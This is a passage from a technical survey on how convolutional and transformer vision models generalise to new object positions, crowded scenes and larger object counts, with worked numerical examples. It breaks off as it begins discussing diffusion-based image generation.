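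Random shifts during training leave the padding in place but make it a less reliable guide to where objects are. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* notes that random cropping also randomises the distance between the padding and the target, and *Padding Aware Neurons* suggests inserting random rows or columns of padding into training images. The shifts of up to 4 pixels in the 2020 ZSMM reduce this reliability only a little. Scattering the training digits over the whole canvas would reduce it much more, but ZSMM would no longer test new positions.

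A smaller receptive field confines border effects to a narrow frame but also removes useful context. Islam and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version limited to a 33-pixel receptive field, again using small photographs on a larger black canvas. With the smaller field, classification accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 82.7%, but the score for labelling each pixel fell from 70.1% to 30.4%. They attribute the larger drop to weaker position information, but missing context may also contribute, because a pixel in the corner of a 32-pixel photograph has only about a quarter of the photograph within its receptive field. The smaller ConvCNP has the same limitation when half of a digit is hidden.

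## Recognising an object in a new place or among others

A classifier with equivariant layers may still give different answers when an object moves, because the readout may treat positions differently and subsampling may alter the features before they reach the readout.

### Dense readouts and global pooling

Suppose a network's convolutional layers detect digits perfectly. One feature map has the value 1 wherever there is a 3 and 0 everywhere else, and a second map does the same for 7s. The canvas has four positions, and every training digit sits at the first. A dense readout flattens the two maps into eight numbers, multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results. A positive total means "3" and a negative total means "7".

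| Weights | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for 3, before training | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Map for 3, after training | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Map for 7, before training | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Map for 7, after training | −2.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

At position 1, a 3 scores 2.0 and a 7 scores −2.0, so the readout classifies both correctly. At position 2, a 3 scores −0.2 and a 7 scores 0.1, so it gets both wrong. At position 3, it gets both right by luck. The weights for inputs that were always 0 in training keep their random starting values, as in the dense layer that Mitchell and Bowers tested on odd numbers.

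With global pooling, which here sums each map, two weights are enough: 2.0 for the first map and −2.0 for the second. A 3 then scores 2.0 at all four positions, because a shift only rearranges the terms of the sum. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, conclude that a network with a stride of one throughout and global pooling at the end is invariant to shifts, even for patterns unlike any in its training data, as long as there are no edge effects. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes an exercise in which students replace a network's global pooling with flattening and check whether it still generalises to unseen positions.

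The gain is smaller in a network that has already learned to tolerate shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* tests modified versions of VGG-16, an older classifier with dense layers at the end, on photographs shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. With the original readout, accuracy was on average 0.09 lower than for centred photographs. Replacing the dense layers with global average pooling and a single small layer reduced this drop to 0.06 and raised average accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66. In a version that added pooled features but kept the flattened ones, the drop was still 0.09. Adding position-independent features is evidently not enough if the readout can still use position-dependent ones.

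### Subsampling and aliasing

Global pooling can't make up for the equivariance lost through stride. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example using max-pooling with a stride of two, which keeps the larger of two neighbouring values. The row below wraps around at its ends, so shifting it loses no values.

| Step | Original row | Row moved one place left |
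|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of two neighbours, at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every other value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average of those values | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every other value, after blurring | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |
| Average of those values | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Taking the maximum at every position is equivariant to shifts, but discarding every other value breaks this. Shifting the pattern then doubles the global average. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as something else. Zhang's remedy is to blur the row with the weights (1, 2, 1)/4 before discarding values. The results for the original and shifted rows still differ, but their averages agree.

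Azulay and Weiss derive the general condition. A response $r(x)$ tolerates subsampling if its values at all positions can be interpolated from the values kept at the grid points $x_i$:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i).$$

Here $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. Summing both sides over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is the sum of $B$ and does not depend on $i$. Pooling over the grid is therefore the same, up to a constant, as pooling over every position, which a shift leaves unchanged. By the sampling theorem, the interpolation is possible only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in $r$. Blurring removes the high frequencies.

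Even after blurring, later layers in a deep network can make the output depend on an object's position again. Azulay and Weiss blur a single 1 with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and keep every second value. Depending on where the 1 was, the result is 0 4 4 0 or 1 6 1 0. Both rows sum to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and sets negative values to 0, as the common ReLU activation does, the first row becomes 0 0 0 0 and the second 0 1 0 0. The sums now differ, so global pooling no longer gives the same answer for both.

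Repeated subsampling makes exact invariance to shifts rare. In the VGG network that Zhang examined layer by layer, the first subsampling left the network equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and each later one doubled that number. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a factor of 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications* (the VGG-16 study) trained simple networks on MNIST with pooling windows of width 2, 3 and 4, and each network's accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of its window width.

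Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on photographs by moving them one pixel and checking whether the predicted class changed. In three networks from the PyTorch software library, it changed for 6% to 7% of ordinary crops and for 18% to 20% of photographs shrunk and placed on a black background. In one version of ResNet-50, it changed for 29% of the shrunk photographs. Much of the difference comes from the unfamiliar size, since predictions became more stable as the photograph on the black background approached the network's standard input size.

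Zhang found that blurring before each subsampling step made ResNet-50's predictions under shifts up to 2.1 percentage points more consistent and raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. But Azulay and Weiss found that networks with this blurring still changed their prediction for about 15% of shrunken photographs.

### Later repairs and current networks

Removing subsampling solves the problem for small images. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the network was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as one with subsampling. For larger images, this approach usually takes too much memory and computation.

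In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) keep the subsampling but let the grid depend on the input. With a stride of two along a row, a layer can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values, and a shift by one swaps the two sets. Their layer keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares. In the max-pooling example, it keeps 1 1 1 1 both before and after the shift. With circular padding, their networks predicted the same class after every shift, even before training.

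This method works when the whole image moves, but adding an object can change the choice of grid. Suppose an object produces the responses 3 1 in the row 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 0. The values in even positions have the larger sum of squares, 9 against 1, so the layer keeps the 3. A second object with the responses 4 1 turns the row into 0 3 1 0 4 1 0 0. Now the values in odd positions have the larger sum, 17 against 10, and the layer keeps only the 1 from the first object. A network can therefore be exactly invariant to shifts and still respond differently to an object because another is present elsewhere in the image, and tests that move whole images cannot reveal this.

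*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) uses training to determine how the layer chooses its grid. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends exact invariance to fractional-pixel shifts, using polynomial activations instead of ReLU. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, whereas the sharp corner in ReLU adds arbitrarily high frequencies. *UNet-AF* (2026) applies similar filtering to networks that output a map. Its filters require more computation than earlier ones because they draw on every pixel of the input.

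Exact guarantees of this kind usually assume that pixels leaving one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, the image loses a column of pixels on one side and gains a new one on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. The networks they tested included the one from *Alias-Free Convnets* and ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. They checked the predicted class and also whether the same photograph was still the closest match, based on the network's internal features, among 1,300 of the same class.

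| Network | Accuracy | Same class, random one-pixel shift | Same class, worst one-pixel shift | Same closest match, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| Alias-free network | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

ConvNeXt-L is much more stable than ResNet-50. Its predicted class stayed the same for 96.3% of random shifts at the largest size tested, 9 pixels. Its features are less stable than its predicted class, which matters if a later component uses the features for something other than classification.

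More recent papers still treat the problem as open. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) says that common pooling layers often respond inconsistently to slight shifts, and that training on shifted images does not enforce true invariance. Vision transformers have the problem too. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a small vision transformer's prediction stayed the same after 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts, and removing the aliasing raised this to 99.2% without lowering accuracy.

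Even so, aliasing seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to recognising an object in a new place. It makes the network's answers change back and forth as an object moves, but they don't necessarily get worse the farther it moves.

### Training at one place and testing everywhere

Networks fail more seriously when objects are moved farther. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers trained networks to classify 50-pixel images placed at the middle of the left edge of a black 224-pixel canvas. They then tested the networks on the same images all over the canvas, so only the position was new. They did this with five sets of ten classes, including MNIST digits, clothing and computer-generated objects.

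The comparison covered five standard networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two modified versions of VGG-16, one with Zhang's blurring and the other with Kayhan's full convolution. All seven reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained position. At other positions, AlexNet and the plain VGG-16 did no better than chance. The modified networks did slightly better than the version they were based on, mostly on digits and Japanese characters.

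DenseNet-121 was the exception, with high accuracy at new positions for most of the image sets. Biscione and Bowers suggest that this may be because each of its layers receives the outputs of earlier layers, but they did not test this. Adding global pooling to VGG-16 gave 98% accuracy across the canvas, but global pooling doesn't fully account for the results, because ResNet-50 has it by design and did poorly. ResNet-50's accuracy formed a checkerboard across the canvas, which suggests that stride was partly responsible. Padding may also have contributed, since ResNet-50 has a large receptive field.

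Every network was more accurate at new positions if it had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before the canvas images. Biscione and Bowers suspected that random cropping during this earlier training had shown the networks objects in many places, so they replaced ImageNet with one of their own image sets, with its objects placed all over the canvas. In most cases the networks could then learn a new set of objects at a single position and recognise them elsewhere far better than chance. This worked best when the first set was more complex than the second. For example, a VGG-16 trained first on letters all over the canvas, and then on digits at one position, recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

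Further training can also destroy the invariance. Networks that had learned the computer-generated objects at every position scored at least 95%. After additional training on the same objects at one position, their accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%. To check whether the invariance had been there to lose, Biscione and Bowers compared the networks' internal responses with the measure

$$I = \frac{T - U}{1 - U},$$

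where $T$ is the average similarity between responses to the same item at two positions and $U$ is the average similarity between responses to different items. A value of 1 means that moving an item makes no difference, and 0 means that it makes as much difference as swapping the item for another. Subtracting $U$ matters because a network that responds identically to everything would otherwise appear perfectly invariant. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on one set of images at all positions, they averaged 0.83 on sets they had never seen, and later training at a single position lowered this.

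Seeing something at every position during training is not enough for a network to recognise objects at new positions. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine regions and showed two of 18 letters in each, so the training images covered the whole canvas but each letter appeared in only one region. The network recognised letters only in the regions where it had seen them, and when it later learned digits at one place, it did not generalise to new positions. Knowing the region narrowed the answer from 18 letters to two, so position-dependent rules were useful during training. When all the letters appeared everywhere except in one quarter of the canvas, the network generalised partially to that quarter.

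*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022), a slightly later study, found that much smaller movements can be enough. Gunasekar added an 8-pixel margin around CIFAR photographs, trained networks on centred photographs, and tested them with the photograph at each of the 289 positions within the margin. A ResNet-18 trained without random shifts scored 90.9% at the centre and 81.8% at its worst position. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation and standardised weights narrowed the range to 88.0–91.5%. With random shifts of up to 4 pixels and mirror images added to the training, all positions scored between 95.6% and 96.0%, including those 8 pixels from the centre.

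This can be reconciled with Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks learn invariance only for images resembling their training data. Gunasekar tested photographs of the usual kind and size and measured average accuracy, while Azulay and Weiss also used unusual images and counted every change of prediction. Learned invariance can be good enough for familiar objects without extending to unfamiliar ones. An image with a second object is unfamiliar in this sense, even when each object is familiar on its own.

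### One label for two objects

Classifiers that name a single digit usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which assumes that exactly one class is present. Suppose an image contains a 3 and a 7. If the 3 scores 5, the 7 scores 6 and the other eight digits score 0, the probabilities are about 27% for 3 and 72% for 7. The output appears to favour the 7 fairly strongly, although both digits are visible. Separate yes-or-no outputs for each class would allow both answers, but they could not show whether the image contains one 3 or two.

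Global pooling makes this worse because it discards which features belong together. For example, if one feature map detects closed loops and another detects straight strokes, global max pooling passes only the maximum of each to the readout.

| Image | Loop | Straight stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 side by side | 1 | 1 |

A readout that has learned to recognise a 9 from these two features will also classify a 1 and a 0 as a 9, however far apart they are. Pooling makes the network reliable when a single object appears in a new place, but it also causes this kind of error when there are two objects.

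Labelling each location separately avoids both problems. The network applies the same readout to each part of the feature maps, with an extra label for "no digit here". The 3 and the 7 then get their own labels, as do two 3s. This classifier is equivariant instead of invariant, which makes it more like the ConvCNP. A later step has to merge the labels when neighbouring locations respond to the same digit.

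In *Multi-Digit Recognition Using A Space Displacement Neural Network*, Matan, Burges and colleagues (1991) at AT&T Bell Laboratories took a network for single handwritten digits and replicated it along a string of digits. This makes even a dense readout equivariant, because the readout's weights become one large filter that slides along the string. A Viterbi module, which searches efficiently for the best-scoring path through a sequence, then combined the outputs into a single reading of the string. The system separated the digits using its feature maps, so it did not have to cut the image into pieces first.

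This is not evidence of zero-shot generalisation, because Matan and colleagues passed training errors back through the Viterbi module, so the network learned from the reading of whole strings. They had good reason to train it this way. Denker and Burges, who worked on both systems, reported a year later that a very good recogniser for single characters "does not in general form a good basis" for reading several (*Image Segmentation and Recognition*, 1992). One likely difficulty is that a recogniser swept across a string also has to label the spaces between characters. A window centred between two 0s contains the right side of the first and the left side of the second, an input that never occurs in training on isolated digits. Because the network is equivariant, it makes the same mistake at every such gap.

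### Crowding

People often fail to recognise an object at the edge of their vision when others are close by, even if nothing covers it. Psychologists call this crowding. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) looked for the same effect in convolutional networks. They trained networks to recognise isolated even digits at positions along a horizontal line, then added one or two flankers, which were characters the networks had not learned to classify, such as odd digits or letters. Each image therefore still had one correct label.

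Recognition got worse as flankers were added or moved closer to the target. Odd digits did more harm than characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, which look less like the targets. Printed letters did the most harm, even though they resemble handwritten digits less. About 40% of their pixels are white, compared with 20% for the other two, and Volokitin and colleagues suggest that their many edges activate more of the network's filters. Moving the target and flankers together made little difference, so the networks handled new arrangements poorly even when they handled changes in position well.

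The low resolution of the images may have exaggerated the effect. According to the paper, the images were shrunk from 1,920 pixels wide to 60 before the networks received them, which reduced each digit from 120 pixels wide to fewer than 4. At the closest standard spacing, the target and two flankers together span about 11 pixels. In the version that ends with global pooling, each feature has a 17-pixel receptive field before that pooling, so it can already mix all three characters. The experiment therefore shows that nearby objects interfere, but it doesn't separate interference in the convolutional layers from interference in the readout.

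Training with flankers helped only when the test used the same arrangement. Networks trained on a target between two odd digits recognised such targets better than isolated ones, but when the spacing doubled, they did worse than on isolated targets. Volokitin and colleagues had more success with a network that processes the centre of the image at high resolution and the surroundings at progressively lower resolution. After training only on isolated digits, it could recognise a digit placed in a photograph of a scene if the digit was near the centre, so such a network would need some way of selecting which part of the image to centre on.

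*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) also found that flankers substantially reduced accuracy. The interference extended much farther than in people and depended less on spacing. A readout that combines features from the whole image would produce this pattern, because a distant flanker would affect its output as much as a near one. To measure how much of the crowding comes from the readout, one could train a global and a per-location readout on the same frozen feature maps and test both with flankers at increasing distances.

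## Counting beyond the trained range

A network may detect six objects correctly after training on three and still give the wrong count, because its readout has to produce a number that was never the right answer in training.

### From feature map to count

Suppose the last feature map has the value 1 at each object and 0 everywhere else, on a canvas with 100 positions. The training images contain up to three objects. The test images contain six, either on the same canvas or on one twice as wide and twice as high, with 400 positions.

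| Readout | 3 objects, 100 positions | 6 objects, 100 positions | 6 objects, 400 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling, linear output | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average pooling, linear output | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Sum pooling, one class per count from 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Density map, summed over the image | 3 | 6 | 6 |

With sum pooling, the readout adds up the map and multiplies the total by a learned weight, which is 1 here. With average pooling, three objects on a 100-cell map give 0.03, so the readout learns a weight of 100. Average pooling extrapolates equally well on the same canvas, because the average is the sum divided by 100. On the larger canvas, the map has 400 cells, so six objects average 6/400 = 0.015 and the output is 1.5 instead of 6.

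Physicists call a quantity extensive if it grows with the size of the system, like a count, and intensive if it doesn't, like a density. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* recommends sum pooling for extensive quantities and average pooling for intensive ones. *Global Sum Pooling* (2018) also uses sum pooling to count cars, people and ears of wheat in large images. Its networks train on small patches and then count a whole image at once. Counting patch by patch with average pooling is less reliable, since the total may be correct only because overestimates in some patches cancel underestimates in others.

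A classifier with one class per count fails to count beyond its trained range even on the original canvas. If it uses a single sum to distinguish 0, 1, 2 and 3, the score for "3" must rise fastest as the sum grows, so "3" also has the highest score for every larger sum. Adding classes for 4, 5 and 6 doesn't help if no training image belongs to them, because training only lowers their scores. *Learning to Count without Annotations* (Knobel, Han and Asano, 2023) describes generalisation to new ranges as impossible by design for such classifiers.

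A density map marks the centre of each object with a small blob whose values add up to 1. The network learns to predict this map, and the sum of the map's values is the count. Because training penalises errors at every location, it is harder for the network to reach the right total without locating the objects. Knobel and colleagues trained such a model on images with 3 to 19 target objects. They pasted 20 objects into every image and varied only how many were of the target type, so the model could not infer the target count from the total number of objects. They report that the model generalises well to photographs with far more objects, from a collection whose counts range from 7 to 3,731. The model is only partly convolutional, because a vision transformer extracts the features and convolutional layers then produce the map.

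Density maps also have limits. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) points out that a fixed blob size causes miscounts when objects appear at other scales, and that training also fixes the range of densities and the visual style a model can handle.

Sums also accumulate small errors. If the value at every position in the example is too high by 0.005, the errors add 0.5 to the total on the training canvas, which a linear output can learn to subtract. On the larger canvas they add 2, so the output for six objects is 6 + 2 − 0.5 = 7.5. A sum-pooling network therefore needs background features very close to zero to work on larger canvases.

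### When one object changes another's features

So far, each object has added the same amount to the map regardless of what else is in the image. Some normalisation layers break this rule. Instance normalisation, for example, subtracts a feature map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole image. If a share $p$ of the positions has the value 1 and the rest have 0, the value at each object becomes

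$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

With three objects on 100 positions, the normalised response at each object is 5.7, and with six it is 4.0. Adding three objects anywhere in the image therefore weakens the response to the original three by about 30%. The normalised map always sums to 0, so sum pooling directly afterwards would lose the count. If a ReLU first sets the negative background values to 0, the sum is 17.1 for three objects and 23.7 for six. An output scaled to give 3 for three objects would then give 4.2 for six.

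A network that uses these statistics can still be equivariant, but the argument from locality no longer applies, as with the ConvNP's image-wide averages. Group normalisation, which helped with displaced photographs in Gunasekar's experiments, also uses whole-image statistics. Batch normalisation usually avoids the problem at test time because it then uses fixed statistics stored during training.

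Attention has a similar effect, because its weights must add up to 1 over the whole image. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, analyse a single attention head that gives each of $n$ identical objects $r$ times as much weight as each background position. With $M$ positions in total, the objects' share of the attention is

$$A(n) = \frac{nr}{M + n(r-1)}.$$

For $M = 100$ and $r = 10$, the first object adds 0.092 to this share and the sixth adds 0.045. Neighbouring counts therefore become harder to distinguish as the number of objects grows. Che and colleagues also prove that the gap between neighbouring counts need not shrink if a parallel path adds nearly the same amount for every object and the rest of the network interferes little enough. The simplest such path is sum pooling over clean detections.

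### Counting defects on a lattice

The lattice study that the pooling rule comes from also tested counting. Its inputs are grids of integers from a physics simulation. These grids can contain chains of altered values called open worms. A worm leaves a detectable defect at each end, so the number of worms is half the number of defects. Opposite edges of the grid join up and the networks use circular padding, so there are no border effects.

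The researchers trained networks on 20,000 grids of 8 × 8 points, each containing zero or five worms, and tested them on grids of up to 64 × 64 points containing 0 to 10 worms. They compared equivariant networks, networks that subsample with a stride of two, and networks that flatten their feature maps. The flattening networks could run only on the 8 × 8 grids. For each type, an automatic search selected the best three designs, and the researchers trained each design 20 times. All the equivariant and strided networks used sum pooling, which preliminary tests had confirmed was necessary for counting, although the researchers published no scores for the alternatives.

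The table gives mean squared errors. I have added the kind of readout, which matters for the interpretation.

| Network | Readout after sum pooling | 0 or 5 worms, 8 × 8 | 0 to 10 worms, 8 × 8 | 0 to 10 worms, up to 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant 1 | Linear | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Equivariant 2 | Linear | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Equivariant 3 | None | 0.009 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
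| Strided 1 | With a hidden layer | 0.00002 | 0.009 | 4.4 |
| Strided 2 | Linear | 0.00008 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| Strided 3 | With a hidden layer | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 2.9 |

A squared error of 4.4 corresponds to a typical error of about two worms. The third equivariant design's error of 1.9 comes mostly from a few bad runs, since its median was 0.04. Accuracy on the trained counts was a poor guide to extrapolation. The first strided design had the lowest error on those counts and the highest on the larger grids.

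The researchers conclude that equivariance is important for this task. They suggest that the second strided design did well because it used max-pooling and had only 132 parameters. But it was also the only strided design with a linear readout. A hidden layer can make the relationship between the sum and the count nonlinear where there is no training data. This would fit the finding that strided and flattening networks did worst with one worm, a count between the two they had trained on. Training the same convolutional layers with both kinds of readout would show how much of the difference is due to equivariance. A later dissertation, *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025), still strongly recommends equivariant networks for problems with this symmetry.

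Stride can also make a network drop part of its input when the canvas size changes. In another task, which used average pooling, the researchers trained networks on 60 × 4 grids and tested them on several other sizes. The strided network did noticeably worse on 100 × 5 grids because its pooling windows were two points wide and left out the fifth column, a fifth of the data. A counting network with the same pooling would miss any object in that column.

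### Counting area instead of objects

If all objects are about the same size, a network can estimate their number by dividing their total area by their average area, without telling the objects apart. Guan and Loew (2021), in *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components in Images*, found that networks learn total area easily. Simple fully connected networks trained on images with 1,000 to 3,000 white pixels counted up to 10,000 white pixels with an error of about 0.1%.

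Guan and Loew then trained four networks to count separate white shapes on a black 256 × 256 canvas. Two were fully connected, one was a small convolutional network designed for MNIST, and one combined VGG-16 with new fully connected layers. Each training set had 10,000 images.

In one experiment, the small convolutional network trained on images of 2 to 40 triangles, with sizes from 2 to 30 pixels, then had to count the shapes in images of 2 to 100. It did well on only one test set, which had triangles of 10 to 20 pixels. Their average size nearly matched that of the training triangles. Images in that set contained up to 100 triangles, so the network extrapolated to numbers above its training range. It failed on larger triangles, smaller triangles and circles.

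This is what one would expect from a network that relies on area. Shapes half as wide cover a quarter of the area, so the network would count six of them as 1.5. A circle covers more pixels than a triangle of the same width, so the network would overcount circles.

When the objects were randomly scattered pixels, VGG-16 was accurate within its training range of 3,500 to 5,000 objects but did fail outside it. Area may have contributed here too. Scattered pixels increasingly touch and merge as more are added, so the relationship between area and number is curved, and a rule fitted to one range would be wrong in another.

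To remove the shortcut, Guan and Loew made images in which the objects always covered about 5,000 pixels in total. After training on images with 5 to 100 triangles, VGG-16 still miscounted circles and triangles of other sizes. However, fixing the total area makes the objects smaller as their number increases, so the network could learn that smaller triangles mean a higher count. The description of the test sets is also inconsistent, because it includes images with as few as two triangles of 10 to 20 pixels, which can't cover 5,000 pixels. The result shows that the network did not learn a general counting rule, but it doesn't show which rule the network learned.

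Guan and Loew conclude that neural networks cannot count connected components in general, partly because a single pixel can join two shapes into one. This is too strong for shapes without holes. On a pixel grid, the outline of every such shape has exactly four more outward corners than inward ones, and a small convolutional network can detect these corners in windows of 2 × 2 pixels. Subtracting the number of inward corners from the number of outward ones and dividing by four gives the exact count for any number of shapes on any canvas. A ring would count as zero because its hole cancels it. A suitable network can therefore represent a general rule for shapes without holes, even though Guan and Loew's networks did not learn one. They do not list sum pooling, which could add up the corners, in any of their four networks.

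### From three objects to thirty

Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, trained a convolutional network on images of at most three squares and tested it on images with up to ten times as many objects. The network was trained, without being given a count, to classify the change between two images of scattered squares as adding a square, removing one or rearranging them. Convolutional and fully connected layers reduced each image to a point in a plane, and a small classifier compared the two points.

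The points for new images with 0 to 30 squares fell along a line, almost perfectly ordered by number. Kondapaneni and Perona estimated the other counts by using the distance between the points for zero and one as a unit. The estimates were within 10–15% of the true number, and slightly too low for large numbers. A standard clustering method could also separate the images by exact number up to about six or eight.

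The classifier itself extrapolated poorly. Its error was below 1% with up to three squares but rose steadily beyond that. The same features therefore supported approximate counting far outside the trained range, but not the task the network was trained on. This may be partly because the classifier needs more precision. It has to detect a change of one square, while a 10% error in counting 30 squares is three squares.

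Here too, the network could be using area as a shortcut. In one version of the experiment, all squares had the same size and brightness, so total brightness closely tracked their number. In another, their widths ranged from 10 to 30 pixels and their contrast also varied, but the line remained. A network that relied on area could still be accurate for large numbers, because differences in size average out. If widths are evenly spread over this range, total area predicts the number of squares with a typical error of about 10% for 30 squares, but 24% for five. The network's separation of small numbers is therefore better evidence that it uses more than area.

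The preprint *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (2021) reports a more direct test of whether the network relied on area. Kondapaneni and Perona compared scenes with similar numbers of squares, such as 16 and 18. A network that relied on area would make more mistakes when the scene with fewer squares had the larger total area. They found no large effect of total area, overall brightness, or the area over which the squares were spread.

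### New appearances

In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) use "zero-shot" to mean counting unfamiliar items rather than counting to unfamiliar numbers. They trained a standard convolutional network to count one to five identical letters, chosen from B, C, D and E. They then tested it on F, G, H and J, and in some tests also changed the brightness of the letters and background. In a harder version, the network had to ignore one or two extra letter As. The table gives the convolutional network's average accuracy over 20 training runs, alongside results for a second model that views the image in a series of glimpses.

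| Test images | Convolutional network | Glimpse-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar letters and brightness | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| New brightness | 81.6% | 98.4% |
| New letters | 72.1% | 98.1% |
| New letters and brightness | 63.0% | 97.1% |
| New letters, with As to ignore | 23.5% | 95.6% |

The number of target letters stayed between one and five throughout, so the convolutional network's errors come from new appearances rather than larger counts. Its readout had one class for each count from one to five, so it could not have output "six".

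The glimpse-based network receives the position of each glimpse separately from its contents, and learns to draw a map of the target letters before giving a count. Part of its success comes from the procedure that places the glimpses near the letters. Without the glimpses' contents, the network still scored 80.4% on new letters and brightness, more than the convolutional network scored with the whole image. It also has one output per count, so its generalisation to new letters does not extend to new numbers.

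Convolutional networks sometimes generalise to new shapes. Yan and Zhou (2017), in *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, trained Inception v3, a network already trained on photographs, to decide whether an image contained exactly three objects. After training on triangles, squares and discs, it was almost perfectly accurate on stars and flower shapes. The task is easier than giving a count, and the earlier training may also have helped.

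### Vision-language models

More recent work has focused on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards and ignore the white ones. The model uses transformers rather than convolutional networks for both images and text. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images had at most 49 black stones. Its accuracy on images was 100% up to 49 black stones and 0% from 50 onwards.

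The image features still contained the right count. Pang and colleagues trained a simple classifier (a probe) to decide from each patch's features whether it held a black stone, using only boards with up to 49 black stones. Adding up the probe's outputs over the board gave the correct total for up to 120 stones. This is essentially sum pooling over local detections, as in the worked example. The model's own answers were often 49, the largest count in its training images, or small numbers such as 5 and 6.

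The model could also compare quantities it could not name. For much of the range from 50 to 99, it was over 70% accurate at classifying whether an image and a text contained equal numbers, but its accuracy fell to chance above that range. Detection was unusually easy because each stone exactly filled one of the patches into which the model divides an image. The experiment therefore isolates the readout well but provides little evidence about detecting crowded objects in photographs.

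Pang and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model that also uses a vision transformer. On 6 × 6 boards, its answers for more than eight stones were close to guessing, while the total from a probe was off by less than 0.1 on average.

Training on small counts can improve answers for larger ones. *Counting Circuits* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on images with 1 to 10 objects. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 48.2% on images with 11 to 20 dots and from 10.4% to 18.3% on images with 21 to 30. After fine-tuning, 93% of answers for 11 to 20 dots were within one of the true count. Counts above 10 were missing only from the fine-tuning data, since the original model could already count some of these images correctly.

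Che and colleagues compared convolution and attention more directly by training a four-layer convolutional network and a four-layer vision transformer on images with 1 to 10 coloured polygons. A simple classifier reached 99% accuracy using the convolutional network's features after 16 passes through the data, but only 75% using the transformer's after 30. Dividing the image into patches causes part of the transformer's difficulty. A transformer learned to count discs perfectly after one pass when each disc was centred in a patch, but needed 14 passes when every disc crossed a patch boundary. The convolutional network learned faster, but all these tests stayed within the trained range, so they don't show whether it extrapolates better.

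Che and colleagues also added small convolutional layers to Qwen3-VL-8B and trained them on counting. Accuracy on photographs with 2 to 10 objects rose from 65.5% to 75.2%. When they replaced the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions, accuracy still reached 73.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the additional training, with a smaller contribution from spatial filtering.

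## Generating images with more objects than in training

An image generator has to place every object itself, usually guided by a condition such as a set of locations or the number of objects to draw. Researchers call it length generalisation when a generator correctly draws more objects than any training image had. Some convolutional generators can do this and others can't, even with the same design and training images.

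### From noise to an image

Most current work on this question uses diffusion models. During training, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to an image, and the network learns to predict the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Each step follows the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images:

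$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] - x}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

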